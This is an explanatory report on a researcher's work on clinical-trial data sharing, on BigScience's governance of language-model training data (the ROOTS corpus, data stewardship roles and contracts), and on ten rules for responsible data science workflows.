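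Naudet and colleagues proposed that the committee certify journals that apply its policy and require sharing unless there is a major obstacle. Journals would temporarily refuse to publish new work by authors who had broken an earlier promise, and funders would withhold support from investigators who did not share. A public dashboard would track promises, deposits and reuse.

Their best evidence for a stricter rule comes from the BMJ and PLOS Medicine, which already required authors to share trial data. In an earlier study, Naudet and others tried to obtain data from trials in those journals, and investigators shared enough for a reanalysis for 46 percent of them (95% interval 30 to 62). That rate is far higher than for the surgical trials or Gabelica's sample, but the rule may not account for the whole difference, because authors who are willing to share may be more likely to choose journals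 that require it. Even with the requirement, investigators did not share enough data for a reanalysis in more than half of the trials.

The group concedes that sanctions and rewards may not work, and wants journals to test them first. One randomised trial suggested that badges for sharing data had no effect in a medical journal. There is also little evidence on whether sharing helps medicine, since outsiders never request most of the data in some large repositories. Naudet and colleagues suggest that clumsy procedures and missing documentation discourage requests, or that the most valuable trials are often those whose data aren't shared. If the second explanation is right, low demand for the available data isn't a good argument against sharing the rest.

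### Rules and results by 2026

The editors have not adopted the proposed certification. In May 2025 the ICMJE ended its list of journals claiming to follow its recommendations. Naudet and colleagues had criticised the list as an unreliable label, and the ICMJE did not replace it with a tested one. The committee's summary of its January 2026 update mentions new guidance on authors' access to data but no move to compulsory sharing (ICMJE, 2026).

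The NIH has required applicants to submit a data management and sharing plan since 2023. For applications due from 25 May 2026, it replaced most of the written plan with yes-or-no questions, after evaluating more than 1,100 plans under the old system (NIH). The first question is whether there will be "maximum appropriate sharing" of the data behind the project's findings (UCSF, *Updated Elements of an NIH Data Management and Sharing Plan*). The agency expects all plans, including those for existing grants, to follow the new format from the 2027 fiscal year (Duke, *NIH DMS Plan Update*). Standard answers are easier to compare and monitor, which is partly why Danchev argued for them, but a "yes" on the form doesn't show that researchers went on to share their data.

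Later studies have also found that researchers promise to share data more often than they make it available. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 600 trials, of which 371 stated an intention to share and 16 had data already available. NIH funding is also a weaker predictor of sharing than Danchev's 89 percent might suggest. *Data Sharing for Pediatric Clinical Trials Funded by the US National Institutes* found that only 29 percent of 213 reports of NIH-funded trials in children declared that data were available, and outsiders could readily get individual records for seven. Danchev's figure came from 45 articles in three elite journals, and almost all the articles in the sample carried a sharing statement.

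More recent checks cover different kinds of research, so they don't form a trend. *Transparency of research practices in cardiovascular literature* (2025) found that readers could easily open the data for 13 of 393 papers. *Data-Sharing Statements Requested from Clinical Trials by Public, Environmental, and Occupational Health* (2025) found that 134 of 202 public health journals asked trial authors for data-sharing statements, but 36 of those 134 had published trial reports without any.

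Missing data limited a 2026 analysis of a hormone treatment used before embryo transfer. *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)* found 28 eligible reports but obtained individual data for only seven, covering 42 percent of the participants. Requests for data from 15 reports received no reply, and correspondence about another four stopped after first contact.

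### A market for data?

Danchev also looked beyond journal rules in a short talk, "Networked Marketplaces for Responsible Sharing of Research Data", at the 2021 conference of the Association for Interdisciplinary Metaresearch and Open Science. His website gives the title but does not explain how such a marketplace would work. His Software Sustainability Institute profile lists "incentives for responsible sharing and reuse" among his interests, which suggests an arrangement that gives people who hold data a reason to release them. With BigScience, he worked on the related problem of who should control the text that developers use to train language models.

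## What has Danchev contributed to the governance of AI training data?

Large language models are AI systems that learn to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text. In 2021 private companies were training most of the largest ones, with little outside scrutiny. BigScience was an attempt to build one in the open. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, planned it with the two French organisations behind the Jean Zay supercomputer. The workshop ran from May 2021 to May 2022 and had 30 working groups, including one on data governance, meaning the rules, roles and tools that determine who may hold, use, change or remove data. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people registered, but the organisers could identify only 365 who contributed to the released products.

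The workshop's text collection, ROOTS, holds 1.6 terabytes in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience used it to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Queen Mary University of London lists Danchev as one of well over 100 authors on the BLOOM paper. He is not an author on the paper about the text collection, *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023).

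Danchev's main published work on governing AI training data is a proposal by Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*. Danchev, then at Essex, is the sixth of its 21 authors. The paper doesn't list who wrote which part, so its ideas can only be credited to the group.

### Text with owners everywhere

The language model BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words. By 2022, another model, Chinchilla, had been trained on more than 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Text on that scale has authors, publishers and subjects in many countries, each with its own copyright and privacy laws.

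Jernite and colleagues criticised existing ways of managing such data. In consortia such as the Linguistic Data Consortium, one organisation decides how others may use a dataset, and the people who appear in it have no say. Public repositories leave legal checks to uploaders, many of whom lack the expertise. Open release makes research easier to check, but unredacted copies of a dataset may circulate for years after someone asks for a deletion.

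The group therefore proposed controlled access. This is closer to the approach of the repositories in Danchev's study of clinical trials, where researchers must apply for patient records, than to open data.

### Eight values

| Value | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Inclusion, representation and non-discrimination | Equal access to cultural resources, and language technology that people can use without meeting prejudice |
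| Autonomy, consent and contestation | Real control for people and communities over whether public collections include their language data |
| Privacy | Control over who can see information that identifies a person |
| Just rewards | A share in the money and other benefits that come from people's language and data |
| Licensing and attribution | Legal control over one's data and work |
| Local knowledge | Priority for local understandings in local decisions |
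| Participation | Values that change with the needs and feedback of those involved |
| Beneficence | "Do no harm" as a limit on all the others |

Three co-leads wrote most of the first planning documents. One of them then marked the values that the documents stated or implied, and a working group of about ten people debated and defined them. An early web page, BigScience's *Data Governance*, lists licensing, privacy, inclusion, autonomy and benevolence. The published list adds local knowledge, participation and just rewards, which give more weight to people outside the founding group. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia had warned that fully open data can let outsiders exploit a community's language, and they pressed for the benefits to be shared fairly.

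### Roles and agreements

The proposal centres on a Data Stewardship Organization, a forum where everyone with a stake in the data can agree on common rules. It would not own the text or decide who gets it.

| Role | Who might fill it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-holders | Writers, publishers, people whom the text describes | Decide whether and how others may use their data |
| Providers | A newspaper, an archive, a research group | Offer data and set conditions |
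| Hosts | A national library, a research institute | Choose what to store, control access and handle removal requests |
| Modelers | Developers and researchers | State what data they need and apply for access |
| Data Stewardship Organization | Representatives of all the other roles | Supplies standard contracts, tools and guidelines |
| Helpers | Lawyers, advocacy groups | Advise on the law and on effects on the public |

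The structure relies on two contracts, one between provider and host and the other between host and modeler. Each party passes on the conditions it received and may add its own, which Jernite and colleagues call contractual flow-down. The second contract also forbids the modeler to share the data and may require the modeler to get a fresh copy after a fixed time. Without these terms, text that a host had deleted would remain in other people's copies.

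Suppose a newspaper wants researchers to use its archive. As the provider, it chooses which articles to offer and allows only research use. It owns what its staff wrote, but a freelance columnist may have kept the rights to her columns, and the newspaper can offer those only on terms she permits.

The national library in the same country agrees to be the host, though it could have refused some or all of the articles. It signs a contract with the newspaper, stores a copy and removes whatever personal details it can find, such as phone numbers.

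A university laboratory abroad then asks for the archive to train a model. The library decides on the request, but it can't waive the research-only condition. The Data Stewardship Organization has no vote, but it keeps a classification of licences that helps the library work out the combined conditions if the laboratory also wants ten other sources. The laboratory promises not to share the text and to fetch a new copy every six months.

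Later, a man finds that a 1998 article names him as a suspect in a theft, and he asks for its removal. The library decides under its country's law, and can use the organisation's guidelines and ask the helpers for advice. If it agrees, it deletes the article, which then disappears from the laboratory's data with the next copy. The newspaper can still keep the article on its website. The model the laboratory has already trained stays as it is, because neither contract, as Jernite and colleagues describe them, requires retraining.

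The hardest question in this example is whether the man's request is justified, because the article is both personal information about him and part of the public record. Jernite and colleagues leave that question to local law and to guidelines that the organisation would still have to write.

The group published a draft contract between provider and host, but parts of it fit poorly with the eight values. Neither side may charge fees or royalties, so "just rewards" are mostly limited to non-financial benefits, such as a cleaned copy of the provider's own data. One clause makes the licence "irrevocable" and "perpetual", while another lets either side end the agreement with 60 days' notice. When it ends, both must stop using the data within 14 days and then delete them, but anything already made from the data is exempt. That exemption would presumably cover a trained model, so a provider who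 withdrew would have no influence over the most valuable product of its text.

### What the group concedes

Jernite and colleagues acknowledged that the first people to write standards tend to protect their own interests, and that BigScience's participants represented only a small part of the world's speakers. To reduce their influence, they compared their values with human rights treaties. They conceded that these treaties also rest on contested ideas and mostly concern individuals and states, not companies and communities. To address this, they allowed the values to change with feedback, but they set out no procedure for changing them. The working group later grew to more than 50 people, and newcomers learned the values along with the plan.

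Conflicting laws were a more immediate problem, and the group names drafting legal agreements as one of its most difficult hurdles. American law allows some uses of copyrighted work as "fair use", while Europe and Japan have their own exceptions for research. It was also unclear how far European privacy law applied abroad. The group proposes local hosts as the solution, so that a person who complains and the host who answers share a legal system. This works well for a local newspaper's local readers, but less well when an article names someone in another country.

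Removal also conflicts with reproducibility. If a host deletes articles every month, two laboratories that train the same model six months apart will use different text, and neither can exactly repeat the other's work. In *Social Context of LLMs*, Jernite, Pai and colleagues (2022) suggest that standard descriptions of the data, together with access for specific purposes, could replace open copies. Outsiders could then inspect what went into a model, but they still couldn't repeat the training exactly without the deleted text.

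### What BigScience put into practice

BigScience carried out only part of the plan. The supercomputer was available only for a limited time, so the groups worked on the rules and the choice of sources in parallel, "with more or less success", as Akiki and colleagues put it. Ideally, the rules would have come first. BigScience also never became a legal entity and had no money for licence fees.

The project was most successful at choosing and documenting sources. At events with language communities around the world, participants catalogued 252 sources, and sources that people had selected and described supplied 62 percent of ROOTS. The other 38 percent came from OSCAR, a collection of text from a general web crawl. Laurençon and colleagues explain that they included it because the project was about a third short of the data it needed to make the best use of its computing budget, and because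 leaving out web text would have made BLOOM hard to compare with earlier models.

They concede that with crawled text it is "next to impossible to identify individual contributors and ask for their consent". This problem affects more than 38 percent of ROOTS, because the chosen sources include WuDao, another web-based collection, which makes up much of the Chinese text. ROOTS also fell short on inclusion. English accounts for 30 percent of the collection, while African languages other than Arabic account for about 0.4 gigabytes, or less than 0.1 percent.

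In June 2022 Jernite, Pai and colleagues were still building the organisation that was to manage access after the workshop. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *The ROOTS Search Tool*, describe the result as a "partial implementation". It included documentation of sources, tools to protect privacy, agreements with some institutions that held data, and access to parts of the collection for specific purposes. They add that the governance structure operated only while the workshop lasted.

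Their search tool restored some of what the plan had promised. Anyone can search ROOTS, read extracts of up to 128 words and flag a passage that seems to violate privacy or copyright. But the flags mainly provide material for governance research, and would lead to removals only if a later project used the same hosts and agreements. The man in the example could find his name and report it, but no host would have to decide on his request.

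BigScience's participants wrote all of these accounts, and four of the eight people who wrote the search tool paper also signed the 2022 proposal. Their version is fairly credible because they are reporting that their own plan was left unfinished. Nobody has therefore tested the main claim, that such an organisation could settle disputes among many countries over a long period.

Lawmakers have since focused on disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, a duty that took effect on 2 August 2025. A California law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. These summaries can show a publisher what kinds of sources a developer used, but a person can't use them to find or remove a particular article.

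### Ten rules for a research team

While BigScience was under way, Danchev also worked on what a single research team can do. In October 2021 he organised and joined the panel "Building Responsible Data Science Workflows" at the PyData Global conference, according to his website. Nearly three years later, Stoudt, Jernite and colleagues (2024) published *Ten simple rules for building and maintaining a responsible data science workflow*. The paper very probably grew out of the panel, since the titles are nearly the same and the acknowledgements begin with the participants of PyData Global 2021. The acknowledgements also include people at three later workshops, two of them at Queen Mary in 2024.

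Danchev's part is clearer here than in the BigScience papers. He is the last of seven authors, all of whom helped to conceive the paper, and he and Sara Stoudt wrote the first draft. In substance, the rules are:

1. Consider early how the findings could do harm.
2. Ask where the data came from, and what biases or privacy risks they carry.
3. Measure progress against the goals, and check for bias, unfairness and gamed metrics.
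4. Revisit the goals and the measures as circumstances change.
5. Test the whole workflow again whenever one part changes.
6. Document the work so that others can find, check and reuse it.
7. Treat collaborators fairly too.
8. Keep reflecting on ethics throughout the project.
9. Make the workflow sustainable, and give people credit for careful work.
10. Explain the process, as well as the results, to a wide audience, including the people it affects.

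The second rule is closest to the 2022 proposal. Researchers often use data that a government or company collected for another purpose, and a measure that suited that purpose may be misleading when used for another. Stoudt and colleagues cite an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients had less access to treatment, so their care cost less, and the algorithm rated them as healthier than equally ill white patients. Consent for one use may also not cover another. Patients in a drug trial may agree to share their records for medical research but not with insurance companies.

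The difficulty with the third rule is that a model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. In an invented example, a tool predicts which defendants will reoffend in two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 people reoffend, and in the second 20 do. In both groups the tool flags 80 percent of those who reoffend and wrongly flags 20 percent of those who don't, so its error rates are equal. But it is right about 40 of the 50 people it flags in the first group, or 80 percent, and only 16 of the 32 it flags in the second, or half.

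A team that chooses its fairness measure after seeing these results can pick the one that makes the tool look fair. Stoudt and colleagues therefore advise teams to consult the people affected, choose the measure beforehand, and register the choice publicly. Preregistration is a standard remedy in metascience for trying several analyses and reporting the most flattering one, and applying it to fairness is one of the paper's more useful ideas.

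The argument for the seventh rule is weaker. Stoudt and colleagues write that findings from decentralised collaborations replicate more often "as they have been tested across different methods and conditions". That explanation goes beyond the evidence in Danchev's eLife study, which found no separate benefit from independent methods.

The paper gives advice but doesn't test whether teams that follow the rules produce fairer or more reliable work. It also acknowledges that careful documentation takes time. Universities often judge researchers by how many papers they publish, so the ninth rule is that universities should reward responsible work when they hire and promote.

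### Teaching the method

Danchev had already put much of the sixth rule into an open course, which he released in June 2021 under a licence that lets others copy and adapt it. He described the course in "Reproducible Data Science with Python: An Open Learning Resource", a 2022 article in the Journal of Open Source Education. He is the article's only author, so it shows his own approach more clearly than the other works in this section.

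The course teaches beginners to code in Python and analyse real data, with topics that include machine learning, causal inference and networks. Students work in Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, results and explanation in one document so that a reader can rerun each step. Danchev and Hamid Nejadghorban also taught Jupyter notebooks in a 2021 training programme run by the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences. Stoudt and colleagues point out that a notebook alone doesn't make an analysis reproducible, because the code may still be disorganised or wrong. At Queen Mary, Danchev teaches undergraduate modules on machine learning and social network analysis.

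### Towards evaluating AI

An earlier version of Danchev's website described his focus as the "transparency and reproducibility" of data science and AI. His current Queen Mary profile instead emphasises the "robustness and reliability" of AI in the social and health sciences, and adds the evaluation of large language models to his interests. Reproducibility does not guarantee robustness, since a model with reproducible results may still fail when a patient's data differ slightly from its training data.

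Danchev's publication list doesn't yet include a study that evaluates a language model. Its one entry from 2025 is "Towards deployment-centric multimodal AI beyond vision and language", a preprint whose first author is Xianyuan Liu. Multimodal AI combines different kinds of data, such as scans, text and sensor readings. A deployment-centric approach plans from the start for the setting in which people will use the system. The university names the first ten authors before "et al.", and Danchev is not among them, so the preprint is weak evidence of his views on how to evaluate AI.
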